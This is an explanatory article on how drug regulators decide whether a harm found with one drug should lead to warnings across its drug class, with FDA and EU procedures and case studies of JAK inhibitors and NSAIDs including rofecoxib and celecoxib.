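# Class effects in drug regulation: when one drug's harm becomes a warning on its relatives

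## Drug classes, safety warnings and the two ways of getting the scope wrong

A class effect is a benefit or harm that the members of a group of drugs share, though not necessarily to the same degree. Drug regulators have to judge whether one exists when some of the drugs have been studied better than others. If drug A, already on sale, turns out to harm some of the people who take it, and nobody has tested a similar drug, B, for that harm, the regulator can warn about A alone or about both. It usually has to choose before anyone knows which is right.

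Dusetzina and Alexander (2011), in *Drug vs Class-Specific Black Box Warnings*, say the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often faces this problem, because many dangers are discovered only after approval and the data often cover only some of the drugs in a class. The FDA warns mainly through the label, a drug's official prescribing information, whose wording it approves. The most prominent warning on a US label is the boxed warning, printed in a box at the top. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs in 250 classes that carry one.

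The term "class effect" first described a benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Ontology-based systematical representation and drug class effect analysis*, trace it to beta blockers, heart drugs that reduce deaths after a heart attack. They calculate the share of drugs in a class that are linked to a harm, and call the harm a class effect only if that share is 100%. This requires data on every drug in the class, which a regulator deciding about drug B lacks.

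### What "class" can mean

A drug class can be defined by chemical structure, biological target or medical use. Benzodiazepines, such as the tranquillizer diazepam, share a chemical structure. Beta blockers share a target, because they all block the receptors through which adrenaline speeds up the heart. Painkillers share a medical use and have little else in common.

A drug can belong to different classes depending on whether it is grouped by structure, target or use. Aspirin is a salicylate by structure. By target it belongs with ibuprofen, since both block the cyclooxygenase (COX) enzymes, which help to produce inflammation, but *Clinical Management of Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drug Hypersensitivity* places ibuprofen in another chemical group, the arylpropionic acids. Aspirin's class by use depends on the product. The World Health Organization's drug classification, which a centre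 in Oslo (WHOCC) maintains, lists aspirin among the painkillers in WHOCC's *ATC DDD Index* but puts products meant for preventing blood clots in a separate group. So a harm found with ibuprofen gives some reason to worry about aspirin if the harm comes from blocking COX, and much less reason if it comes from the shape of the ibuprofen molecule.

Dose and route complicate the grouping further. WHOCC's *Structure and principles* gives the example of finasteride, which has one code as a low-strength tablet for baldness and another as a high-strength tablet for an enlarged prostate. Different patients take the same molecule at different doses, so a harm that depends on dose might matter in only one of the two uses.

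Official class names don't settle which sense applies. The FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2009) allows a class to be based on mechanism of action, physiologic effect or chemical structure, and calls for the name most informative to doctors. It lists "nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug" (NSAID, the family of aspirin and ibuprofen) as an example of a class based on chemical structure. That is odd, because the hypersensitivity review divides these drugs into nine chemical groups, so it would be wrong to infer from the name that they are chemically alike.

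Even when sources use the same name for a drug class, they can list different drugs under it. Winnenburg and Bodenreider (2014), in *A framework for assessing the consistency of drug classes across sources*, looked up "fluoroquinolones", a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. The WHO system has two groups with that name, one with 8 drugs for the eyes and one with 20 that act on the whole body, while the index of the US National Library of Medicine has a single group of more than 50 compounds. It is therefore unclear which drugs a warning on "all fluoroquinolones" covers until someone specifies the list.

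### Whether a harm should carry over

Whether B is likely to share A's harm depends on how A causes it. A harm is an on-target effect if it comes from the same biological action that makes the drug work. Bleeding from drugs that prevent clotting is a clear example, because these drugs also prevent the clots the body needs to stop bleeding. If B acts on the same target, it should cause the same harm, roughly in proportion to how strongly it acts.

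An off-target effect occurs when a drug acts on something other than its intended target. A shared target is therefore little evidence of whether B will have the same effect. A shared chemical structure may be better evidence, since two similar molecules may well fit the same unintended protein.

Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, has one harm that it shares with a related drug and one that it doesn't. Like the older drug gefitinib, it blocks a growth-signalling protein called EGFR. The skin also needs EGFR to renew and repair itself, and *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy* lists the same acne-like rash for both drugs. Osimertinib can also damage the heart. *Addressing Challenges in Targeted Therapy for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* reports that gefitinib does not, and uses the two drugs to illustrate its general rule that on-target harms are usually shared across a class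 and off-target harms usually aren't.

An idiosyncratic reaction is a rare harm that depends on the particular molecule and patient and cannot be predicted from the drug's main action. *Adverse drug reactions*, by Edwards and Aronson, describes a similar category, reactions that do not follow the dose, with the mnemonic "bizarre". When one drug causes an idiosyncratic reaction, there is only weak reason to expect that a related drug will not. Allergy depends heavily on the individual patient, yet Bindel and Seifert list allergic reactions as a boxed-warning harm shared by the penicillins and the chemically related cephalosporins.

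Broad warnings would be a good default if most harms were on-target, but *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* holds that most adverse effects come from off-target actions. In practice, the mechanism is often the last thing anyone works out, so the regulator may have to decide about drug B while pharmacologists still disagree about how drug A causes harm.

### The evidence and its blind spots

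The most trustworthy evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign treatment by chance. The groups differ, on average, only in their treatment, so a difference in harm is hard to blame on anything else. Most trials, however, are designed to show that a drug works, and are too small or too short to detect an uncommon harm. Observational studies compare people who took a drug in ordinary care with people who did not. They can cover millions of patients, but if doctors tend to give a drug to sicker patients, it will look dangerous even if it isn't. Animal studies can reveal a hazard before any person is exposed to it, but the doses and species may not resemble human use. All three kinds of evidence can inform a drug's label. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* notes that boxed warnings usually rest on human data, and that US rules do not require proof of causation before a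 warning is added.

Spontaneous reports are accounts of suspected side effects that doctors, patients or lawyers send voluntarily to a regulator or a company. They are good for finding rare and strange events but very poor for finding a small rise in a common one. Suppose a million people take a drug, and 10,000 of them would have a heart attack in a year anyway. If the drug raises the rate by a fifth, 2,000 more people will have one. That public health disaster could pass almost unnoticed, because the extra heart attacks look like the others and doctors can already attribute them to age, smoking or diabetes. Twenty extra cases of sudden liver failure in the same million would attract far more attention, since that condition normally strikes only a few people per million in a year. Spontaneous reports also don't show how many people took the drug, and publicity about a suspected harm prompts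 more reports.

Common harms therefore need trials or large observational studies, and the results are usually given as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In an invented trial with two groups of equal size, 110 patients on drug B and 90 on a placebo have heart attacks. The hazard ratio is about 1.22, a rise of 22%. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size, so researchers add a confidence interval, the range of values that the data are compatible with at a stated level, usually 95%. Here the interval runs from roughly 0.93 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with anything from 7% fewer heart attacks to 61% more. A press release could truthfully state that the trial "found no significant increase", but this result would not show that the drug is safe. With ten times as many heart attacks in each group,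 the interval would narrow to between 1.12 and 1.33, which is strong evidence of harm.

Such precision is expensive. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 940 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.2. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year, the trial needs about 86,000 patient-years of follow-up (a patient-year is one person followed for one year). Few companies will pay for this when nobody yet suspects their drug of causing harm.

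So the published record on B is often empty, which makes it easy to misread. In *Exploring adverse drug events at the class level*, Winnenburg, Sorbello and Bodenreider (2015) used a computer analysis of 189,800 medical articles to try to separate true class effects from harms limited to a few members of a class. To score a drug for a given harm, they divided the share of its articles that mention the harm by the same share for all other drugs. In one clear pattern, every statin (a family of cholesterol drugs) was linked to severe muscle breakdown. In another, the SSRI antidepressants citalopram and escitalopram scored about 20 for a heart rhythm disturbance, while sertraline and paroxetine, also SSRIs, scored between 1 and 2.

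The team could test only 488 of 794,223 combinations of a drug class and a harm. In nearly all the others, at least one drug had no reported link to the harm, and the literature didn't show whether that drug was harmless or unexamined. About three quarters of the 488 looked like class effects. That figure isn't the probability that a drug shares a harm found in another drug of its class, because a combination entered the 488 only if every drug in the class already had at least one report linking it to the harm.

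### Two errors and a sum

A regulator can apply a class warning too broadly or too narrowly. Over-extension means applying a warning to drugs that later evidence shows do not cause the harm, or do not cause it in the use warned against. It harms patients who stop a helpful drug or never start it, and who end up with a worse treatment or none. Over time, doctors also take less notice of each warning as more drugs carry one.

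Under-extension means putting a warning on drug A but not on its relative B, when later evidence shows that B causes the same harm. Patients on B continue to be harmed, and their number may grow, because the warning on A alone makes B look like the safe alternative and A's patients switch to it. Doctors do not reliably correct for this on their own. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* reports that after the manufacturer withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, some studies found that prescribers treated its danger as a property of the whole class, and other studies did not.

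Drugs in the same class often carry different warnings. Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2011), in *Different Black Box Warning Labeling for Same-Class Drugs*, compared 176 drugs in 20 classes and found 15 boxed warnings, spread over 9 of the classes, that some members carried and others did not. In 10 cases the other labels had the information in less prominent text, and in 5 they lacked it. The median time since the warning had first appeared on a relative was 66 months. Labels within a class can therefore differ for years, though the 15 cases are not necessarily all under-extension, since some of the drugs without the boxed warning may have been safer.

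An invented example makes the trade-off between the two errors concrete. Suppose that if B shares A's hazard, a warning on B saves 250 lives a year, and that if B does not, the warning costs 50 lives a year by driving patients off a useful drug. Let *p* be the probability that B shares the hazard. The warning saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

250 × *p* > 50 × (1 − *p*),

which holds once *p* exceeds 50/300, or about 17%. On these numbers the regulator should warn even if it thinks B is probably innocent. A regulator that waited until the hazard was more likely than not would, on average, lose lives by waiting.

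The threshold rests on two numbers, and the 50 is usually the less reliable because it depends on where patients go when they leave B. If they move to a third relative with the same hazard, even a correct warning saves nobody. If half of doctors ignore the warning, the gain and the loss both halve, so the threshold stays at 17%. The calculation leaves out any effect on other drugs. For example, a warning on B may weaken the effect of the one on A.

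A bigger omission is time. Suppose the probability that B causes the harm is 30%, and a trial could settle the question in two years. Warning now saves an expected 40 lives a year (75 saved less 35 lost). After the trial, the regulator can warn only if B does cause the harm, which saves an expected 75 a year. Over ten years, warning now and keeping the warning whatever the trial finds saves an expected 400 lives. Waiting for the trial and then acting on it saves 600. Warning now and removing the warning if the trial clears B saves 680. So at 30%, nearly double the threshold, an immediate warning is the best of the three options if the regulator would remove it after a trial cleared B, and the worst if it wouldn't.

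Removing the warning is harder than it looks from the arithmetic. Someone has to pay for the trial, and a warning reduces the sales that would justify the expense. Patients and their doctors may also be reluctant to join a study of a drug with a boxed warning. Officials have an incentive to leave the warning in place, because they are easy to blame if they lift it and deaths follow, while nobody reports the 50 deaths a year caused by the lack of a useful drug.

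## How regulators put a warning on a whole class

A regulator that has decided to warn about drug B still has to get the warning onto B's label, and the company that sells B may not want it there. Until 2007 the FDA could only ask the company to change the label, but it can now order a change for one drug or for every drug in a class. The EU has its own procedures with a similar result.

### Levels of warning

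A harm can appear in several places on a US label. The adverse reactions section lists the unwanted effects that a drug plausibly causes, including mild ones. The "Warnings and precautions" section covers harms serious enough to affect whether or how a doctor prescribes the drug. A contraindication rules the drug out for certain patients because the risk to them clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The boxed warning usually summarizes a danger of death or serious injury that the label describes more fully further down. The boxed warning is the most visible of these, but a contraindication is stricter, since many drugs with a boxed warning remain a reasonable choice for most of the people who take them.

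The FDA can also publish a safety communication, a notice to doctors and patients that leaves the label unchanged and doesn't need the company's agreement. If a label warning seems too weak, the agency can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which may restrict distribution, for example to specially certified pharmacies. As a last resort, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval, but threatening to do so is a poor way to settle a dispute over a label's wording, because withdrawal would also take the drug away from the patients it helps.

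Before 2007, the FDA had few ways to press a company to change a drug's label. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013), a guidance document for companies, describes negotiations over labels as often protracted. If a company refused a change, the agency could start to withdraw the drug, publicize the danger itself, or treat the drug as "misbranded", meaning that its label was legally inadequate. The FDA had only these limited powers when it decided in 2005 to put a warning on all NSAIDs.

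### The power to order a change

In September 2007 Congress added section 505(o)(4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the FDA require a label change when the agency learns of "new safety information" about a serious risk, such as death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or a birth defect. The information can come from a trial, a spontaneous report, the medical literature or other scientific data that the agency considers appropriate. A new analysis of old data is enough. The definition doesn't require a trial of the drug whose label will change, which leaves room for class warnings.

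A biotechnology trade group, BIO (2011), asked the FDA to exclude information based on "mere supposition or extrapolation". Excluding extrapolation would have blocked many class warnings. BIO also asked the FDA to explain how it would judge whether a finding was relevant to more than one drug in a class. The 2013 guidance does not include the exclusion. It describes the definition as broad and gives no test of relevance.

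The procedure has short deadlines. Suppose the FDA writes to the manufacturer of drug B on 1 March. The letter gives the source of the new information, a brief description of the risk and the wording the agency wants. By 31 March the company must submit either a revised label or a statement of why no change is warranted. If the FDA disagrees with the response, the two sides have until 30 April to discuss it, unless the FDA extends the period. The agency then has until 15 May to approve the agreed wording or order its own. The company can appeal against an order within 5 days. Otherwise it must submit the ordered text within 15 days, by 30 May. If the company ignores the first letter, the FDA can issue an order at once, without a discussion period.

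A company that defies an order breaks the law. Fines start at up to $250,000 per violation and can double every 30 days, to a maximum of $10 million in a single proceeding. These fines are small compared with the revenue from a drug with large sales. The bigger threat is that the company is barred from shipping the drug in interstate commerce, and the government can seize it.

The FDA expects orders to be rare, and most companies seem to comply without objecting. In the Federal Register, the agency estimated that 36 companies a year would file a rebuttal, while 351 would post new labels. The power to order label changes does not apply to nonprescription drugs, so the FDA has to use other means to change the label of over-the-counter ibuprofen.

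### When one company disagrees

If the new information concerns several drugs, the FDA writes to all the companies on the same day. Suppose three companies receive a letter, two accept the wording, and the third argues that its drug is different. The FDA can accept the rebuttal and exempt that drug, or reject it and order the change. Either way, the other two companies do not have to wait for the dispute to end.

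Under the 2013 policy, the FDA reviews every response before deciding, then approves a common change for the whole class on the same day, unless there is a "well-justified, scientific rationale" for different wording on different labels. A proposed revision, FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), omits that exception. It says the agency will try to harmonize the wording and may set one closing date for discussion with all the companies. The FDA still listed the revision as a draft in August 2026.

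*Safety label guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that PhRMA, the lobby group for large US drug companies, wants the FDA to acknowledge that class wording can be wrong when there is a sound scientific basis for treating drugs in a class differently. PhRMA also objects that, under a common closing date, a company whose rebuttal fails has less time to draft a label. Such a company might end up with wording that its competitors wrote.

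The draft partly answers the first objection, because a company can still argue that the change is unwarranted for its own product. But a company may accept that its drug carries some risk and still have good evidence that the risk is smaller than with competing drugs. Such a company needs different wording rather than an exemption, which the deleted sentence covered. The FDA would lose little by restoring the sentence, since it would still decide which rationales are good enough.

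Publicity is also disputed. In 2013 the FDA said it would post notification letters that concern more than one drug. The draft leaves posting to the agency's discretion. A Yale group, the Collaboration for Regulatory Rigor, Integrity, and Transparency, wants the FDA to publish the letters with a summary of its evidence. PhRMA wants no announcement until the process is over, because a public warning looks final even while the company is still contesting it.

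The process is different for generic drugs, which are copies approved by reference to the original drug. With few exceptions, a generic's label must match the original's. If the labels differed, doctors might think one version was safer when both contain the same active ingredient. A generic manufacturer that learns of a new danger must therefore report its concern to the FDA instead of adding a warning itself. The FDA then decides whether both labels should change. After it approves a new label for the original, generic manufacturers have 30 days from the agency's notice to copy the change. If the original is no longer on sale, the FDA can write to the generic manufacturers directly.

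### The European route

In the EU, safety questions go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) whose members come mostly from national regulators. Much of its work is assessing signals, which are hints of a new link between a drug and a harm. It can then close the matter, ask companies for more data or recommend new label wording.

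Bigger questions may need a referral, a procedure that examines a drug or a whole class for all member states at once. Its legal basis depends on the drugs and on the urgency:

- Article 31 of Directive 2001/83/EC covers questions that affect the interests of the EU as a whole. It can take in many products, including those that national regulators approved.
- Article 107i of the same directive is for urgent cases, for example when a member state is considering suspending a drug.
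- Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004 is for drugs with a single EU-wide approval, which the European Commission grants.

The PRAC can only make recommendations. If any of the drugs has an EU-wide approval, the recommendation goes to the EMA's main committee on human medicines, which adopts an opinion, and the Commission then makes a binding decision. If all the drugs have national approvals, the recommendation goes to a coordination group of the member states. If the member states agree unanimously, they carry out the group's position themselves. Otherwise, the Commission decides. A referral therefore ends in a single outcome for all the drugs under review, whereas the FDA has to reach agreement with each company in turn.

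### A worked case: the JAK inhibitors

Janus kinase (JAK) inhibitors calm an overactive immune system by blocking enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals inside cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of them, tofacitinib, for rheumatoid arthritis in 2012, on condition that its manufacturer, Pfizer, run a large safety trial. The trial, later known as ORAL Surveillance, compared tofacitinib with TNF blockers, older arthritis drugs that block an inflammatory protein.

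The patients were at least 50 years old and had at least one risk factor for heart disease, so heart attacks would be frequent enough to compare the groups. The trial randomly assigned 1,455 of them to the approved dose of tofacitinib, 1,456 to double that dose and 1,451 to a TNF blocker (FDA, 2021). Median follow-up was about four years. The trial was meant to show that tofacitinib was not much worse than the older TNF blockers. To succeed, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to be below 1.8 for both major heart events (heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease) and cancer.

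It failed on both measures. With the two doses combined, the hazard ratio was 1.33 for major heart events (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.94) and 1.48 for cancers other than the milder skin cancers (1.04 to 2.09). The cancer result is evidence of a real difference. The heart result is weaker because its interval includes 1. The FDA still concluded that tofacitinib raises the risk of heart events, and it reported that heart events, blood clots and deaths all increased with the dose, which is less likely to happen by chance.

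Without a placebo group, there was no way to tell whether TNF blockers had protected patients to some extent, which would make tofacitinib look more harmful than it is. That hardly matters to an arthritis patient choosing between the two, but it matters more in eczema, which doctors treat with some JAK inhibitors but not with TNF blockers.

On 1 September 2021 the FDA announced that the boxed warning on tofacitinib would cover heart events, cancer, blood clots and death, and that two other JAK inhibitors, baricitinib and upadacitinib, would carry the same warnings. The FDA said that these two drugs had not been studied in trials like the one on tofacitinib, so their risks were not adequately known, but that they might have similar risks because they "share mechanisms of action" with it. The agency also reserved all three drugs for certain patients in whom TNF blockers had failed or caused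 intolerable side effects. The new labels were in place by December.

Under this reasoning, missing data is a reason to warn, which is consistent with weighing the two errors against each other. The trial had also measured how patients on TNF blockers fared, so the evidence on the alternative treatment was unusually clear. The FDA defined the class by both target and medical use. It left out two other JAK inhibitors, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, because doctors use them for blood disorders, and said that their labels needed different updates. Even within the class, the targets differ somewhat, since there are four JAK enzymes and the drugs block them in different proportions.

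PhRMA argued in 2025 that section 505(o)(4) does not allow the FDA to narrow a drug's approved uses. It said that doing so amounts to a partial withdrawal, for which Congress created a separate procedure. In its 2021 announcement, the FDA narrowed the uses of three drugs without naming its legal basis.

New drugs in the class also received the warning. The Pharma Letter's *US FDA green lights two JAK inhibitors for atopic dermatitis* reports that the FDA approved abrocitinib, a new eczema drug, with strong warnings soon after the label changes.

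The EU reached a similar conclusion in 2022, after an Article 20 review of five JAK inhibitors: tofacitinib, baricitinib, upadacitinib, abrocitinib and filgotinib. Besides the drugs' shared mechanism, the review had early results from an observational study, which suggested that arthritis patients on baricitinib also had more major heart problems and clots than those on TNF blockers. Under the EU restriction, people aged 65 or over, smokers and long-term former smokers, and people with a raised risk of heart disease or cancer should take these drugs only if they have no suitable alternative. This keeps the restriction closer to the kind of patient in whom the trial found the harm.

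In July 2026 the PRAC extended the rule to ritlecitinib, a JAK inhibitor for severe patchy hair loss that reached the market after the review. Gesund.at's *Ritlecitinib* (2026) describes the same limit on use in risk groups. Centrum.cz's *Máte ho doma?* cites US data on the drug covering 2,085 patient-years, with one heart attack, one clot in the lung and seven cancers other than the milder skin cancers. These data show little sign of harm, but they include far too few events to rule it out. Detecting a hazard ratio of 1.33 takes about 390 heart events by the standard formula.

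Baricitinib still carried its boxed warning in September 2026, when the FDA approved it for severe hair loss in patients as young as 12 (Eli Lilly, *FDA approves Lilly's Olumiant (baricitinib) for pediatric patients 12 years of age*, 2026). These patients are very unlike those in ORAL Surveillance. Ackerman (2026) makes a similar complaint about eczema in *ABCs in Dermatology*, saying that warnings from an arthritis trial still shape prescribing even though long-term data show few new safety signals.

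Young patients should produce few signals whether or not the drugs share tofacitinib's hazard. If 1 in 10,000 of them would have a major heart event in a given year, a hazard ratio of 1.33 adds one event for every 30,000 patients treated for a year. Doctors would probably never notice it. The small size of the risk also supports the dermatologists in practice, because it would seldom be a good reason to refuse a young patient with severe eczema a drug that works. The heart warning could therefore be right about baricitinib and upadacitinib and still deter many patients whose added risk is very small.

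## Rofecoxib, celecoxib and the warning on all NSAIDs

In April 2005 the FDA decided that every prescription NSAID except aspirin should carry a boxed warning about heart attacks and strokes. Most of these drugs had never been in a trial that could detect such harm. The evidence came mainly from a newer group of NSAIDs designed to be gentler on the stomach.

NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking the COX enzymes, which the body uses to make signalling molecules called prostaglandins. COX-2, one of the two main forms, appears mostly in inflamed tissue, and blocking it gives most of the pain relief. COX-1, the other, is active all the time in many tissues, including the stomach, where its products protect the lining. The older NSAIDs block both forms, so they ease arthritis but can also cause ulcers that bleed, sometimes fatally. Newer NSAIDs called coxibs block COX-2 and largely spare COX-1. By 2004,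 American doctors could prescribe three of them: celecoxib (Celebrex), rofecoxib (Vioxx) and valdecoxib (Bextra).

Sparing COX-1 might be bad for the heart. The walls of blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which widens the vessels and discourages clots. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which does the opposite. A drug that blocked only COX-2 would reduce prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which might make clots more likely. The pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald is the best-known advocate of this hypothesis. If he is right, the harm is an on-target effect, and it should be worst with the most selective drugs. Low-dose aspirin should also remove much of the danger, since it stops platelets from making thromboxane.

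### Two trials of rofecoxib

Merck, which made rofecoxib, ran the VIGOR trial to show that the drug caused less stomach bleeding than naproxen, an older NSAID. The trial followed 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis for about nine months. Those on rofecoxib took 50 mg a day, more than the label recommended for long-term use. They had less bleeding, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib*, from the US consumer group Public Citizen, gives a relative risk of 2.38 for all serious clotting events on rofecoxib compared with naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00).

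VIGOR had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 58% of serious clotting events, whereas low-dose aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents about a quarter.

The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which removed the ambiguity. Merck was testing in about 2,600 people over three years whether 25 mg a day would prevent colon polyps. The review *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives the rates as 1.5 cardiovascular events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, or about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 people treated. The rates began to diverge only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

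### Conflicting results for the other coxibs

Within months the FDA had results from long trials of celecoxib and of two coxibs it had not approved, lumiracoxib and etoricoxib. The table follows the summary in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), a memorandum in which two senior FDA officials argued for the class warning. The ratios are for serious cardiovascular events, mainly heart attacks, strokes and deaths, though the definition varied between trials.

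| Trial | Drug and dose | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVe | rofecoxib 25 mg once a day | placebo | about 2 |
| VIGOR | rofecoxib 50 mg once a day | naproxen | about 2 |
| APC | celecoxib 200 mg twice a day | placebo | 2.5 |
| APC | celecoxib 400 mg twice a day | placebo | 3.4 |
| PreSAP | celecoxib 400 mg once a day | placebo | 1.1 |
| ADAPT | celecoxib 200 mg twice a day | placebo | no increase (preliminary) |
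| CLASS | celecoxib 400 mg twice a day | diclofenac, ibuprofen | no difference |
| TARGET | lumiracoxib 400 mg once a day | naproxen | 1.44 |
| TARGET | lumiracoxib 400 mg once a day | ibuprofen | 0.79 |
| EDGE | etoricoxib 90 mg once a day | diclofenac | 1.07 |

APC and PreSAP, two trials of celecoxib for preventing colon polyps, had nearly identical designs but results that are hard to reconcile. At the same total of 400 mg a day, celecoxib more than doubled cardiovascular risk in APC, where patients took it in two doses, but caused almost no increase in PreSAP, where they took it in one. Splitting the dose might matter because it would keep COX-2 blocked for more of the day. A later meta-analysis of six placebo trials of celecoxib, with 7,950 patients, gave hazard ratios of 1.1 for 400 mg once a day, 1.8 for 200 mg twice a day and 3.1 for 400 mg twice a day. But APC and PreSAP were among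 the six, so the pooled figures partly reflect the same conflicting results.

Most comparisons with older NSAIDs showed no difference. CLASS had about 8,000 patients and EDGE about 7,100. At one event per 100 patients a year, a year-long trial of 8,000 people would have about 80 events. By the standard formula, that is enough to detect a doubling of risk, but detecting a hazard ratio of 1.3 requires about 460 events. These trials could have missed a moderate difference between a coxib and an older drug.

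TARGET was larger, with about 18,000 patients, but it ran as two halves, one comparing lumiracoxib with naproxen and the other comparing it with ibuprofen. The event rate on lumiracoxib was 1.1 per 100 patient-years in the naproxen half and 0.58 in the ibuprofen half, although the drug and dose were the same. The most likely explanations are that the halves enrolled different kinds of patients or that much of the difference was due to chance. The difference between lumiracoxib and the older drug was not statistically significant in either half.

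### The argument for warning about every NSAID

Jenkins and Seligman began with the placebo-controlled trials. They accepted that celecoxib and rofecoxib raised cardiovascular risk, relying on APC and APPROVe even though other placebo-controlled trials had not replicated those results. Valdecoxib had not been tested in any long trials. In two short trials in patients who had just had heart bypass surgery, it roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events, while a similar trial after general surgery found no difference. Jenkins and Seligman thought it reasonable, for the sake of public health, to assume that long-term use of valdecoxib was as risky as that of the other coxibs.

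They then reasoned that if celecoxib is more dangerous than a placebo, and the older drugs ibuprofen and diclofenac are about as dangerous as celecoxib, then the older drugs are probably more dangerous than a placebo too. CLASS supports this reasoning better than its size suggests, because it used celecoxib at 800 mg a day, the dose that had more than tripled the risk in APC. If ibuprofen and diclofenac were harmless, a difference that large should have shown up even with 80 events.

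The weak point in this inference is that patients took celecoxib for an average of 33 months in APC but for a year at most in CLASS. If the harm takes more than a year to appear, as APPROVe suggested for rofecoxib, CLASS would have found no difference even if ibuprofen was safe. In VIGOR, however, the groups diverged after about two months. Jenkins and Seligman could not settle the question and claimed only that the trials supported a risk from "at least some" of the older drugs.

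The FDA's 2005 list of products affected by the warning includes 17 non-selective NSAIDs, but only ibuprofen, diclofenac and naproxen had been in the large comparisons. Officials included the other 14 because they belonged to the same family and nobody had shown them to be safe. They refused to treat decades of uneventful sales as reassurance, since spontaneous reports would have missed a small rise in heart attacks. Better data would have to come from studies that had not begun, which might take years.

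Jenkins and Seligman also wanted doctors to know that switching a patient from a coxib to an older drug might not reduce the risk. They therefore recommended treating the harm as a class effect "pending the availability of data" from long trials.

Regulators presumed that NSAIDs shared the risk, so a drug could receive the warning without a trial of its own. To avoid it, a drug would need large, long trials that clearly showed no increase in risk. Aspirin met that standard because such trials had shown that it prevents heart attacks in some patients. It also blocks platelets irreversibly, which other NSAIDs do not.

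Of the remaining drugs, naproxen had the strongest case for exemption, but it received the warning too. Rofecoxib had done worse than naproxen in VIGOR, and lumiracoxib had tended to do worse than naproxen in TARGET. The officials doubted that naproxen was safer because preliminary ADAPT data showed more events on naproxen than on celecoxib or placebo, and because event rates on naproxen and ibuprofen in the two halves of TARGET were almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.74 per 100 patient-years.

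The TARGET comparison is a poor argument. If the naproxen half of the trial enrolled patients at higher risk, as the lumiracoxib rates suggest, then naproxen's similar rate counts in its favour. Comparing each drug with lumiracoxib puts naproxen's risk at about 0.55 times that of ibuprofen (0.79 divided by 1.44). That estimate is very uncertain, but it points in the opposite direction from the memorandum's.

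Jenkins and Seligman also doubted the COX-2 hypothesis, because coxibs had not been clearly riskier than ibuprofen or diclofenac and because low-dose aspirin had not removed the extra risk in several studies. The comparison with diclofenac proves little. The 2026 review *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications* describes diclofenac as just as COX-2 selective as celecoxib, so the two should be about equally risky if the hypothesis is right. Jenkins and Seligman acknowledge in a footnote to their memorandum that the selectivity of coxibs overlaps with that of other NSAIDs. The results with ibuprofen and aspirin are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

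Officials widened the warning because they were not sure that COX-2 selectivity caused the harm, which left them no clear basis for separating some NSAIDs from others. If they had been sure, they would have had good reason to limit it to the coxibs.

FDA officials extrapolated furthest with bypass surgery. The evidence came from valdecoxib alone, but they recommended contraindicating every NSAID except aspirin just after the operation. They called this extrapolation logical, given how serious the cardiovascular events were and how vulnerable the patients were. An unnecessary contraindication would also do fairly little harm, since it covered a short period in hospital, when patients can take other painkillers.

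### The votes and the European alternative

At a joint meeting in February 2005, two FDA advisory committees had voted 28 to 0 that the labels of the older NSAIDs should mention the lack of long-term trials of their effects on the heart. They did not vote on a boxed warning, which would have been much stronger, though Jenkins and Seligman reported that many members spoke in favour of one. According to Pink Sheet's *COX-2 Cardio Risk Is Class Effect, But Varies By Drug And Dose*, several members thought the data too inconclusive for a "global" statement even about the coxibs. The committees also voted 31 to 1 that celecoxib should stay on sale.

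The FDA asked the makers of all NSAIDs to adopt new labels, with a boxed warning that all NSAIDs "may have a similar risk". Celecoxib's label also had to describe the APC results, so one of the best-studied drugs in the class had one of the most alarming labels. Low-dose ibuprofen and naproxen remained available without prescription, with more specific advice on the packet, because the FDA saw no sign of harm from a few days' use.

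The European Medicines Agency reached a different conclusion at about the same time. As FDA's *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk* (2014) recounts, the European agency banned coxibs for patients with heart disease, a previous stroke or narrowed leg arteries, and advised caution in those with risk factors such as smoking or diabetes. For the older drugs, it said only that a small increase in risk could not be ruled out, especially at high doses over long periods.

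The European rule was stricter about coxibs and milder about other NSAIDs. A European with arthritis and heart disease could no longer take celecoxib but could still take diclofenac. Nobody had yet compared the two drugs with enough data to show whether this made the patient any safer.

### Harms that belonged to one drug

The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, and Pfizer suspended sales. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, because no data showed that it was worse with valdecoxib than with other NSAIDs. Valdecoxib stood out for rare reactions in which the skin blisters and can peel away. Other NSAIDs can cause the same reactions, but reports were more frequent for valdecoxib than for other coxibs. The drug already had a boxed warning for them, and the FDA had received seven reports of deaths. Doctors could not predict which patients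 were in danger, and valdecoxib had no proven advantage over more than 20 alternatives.

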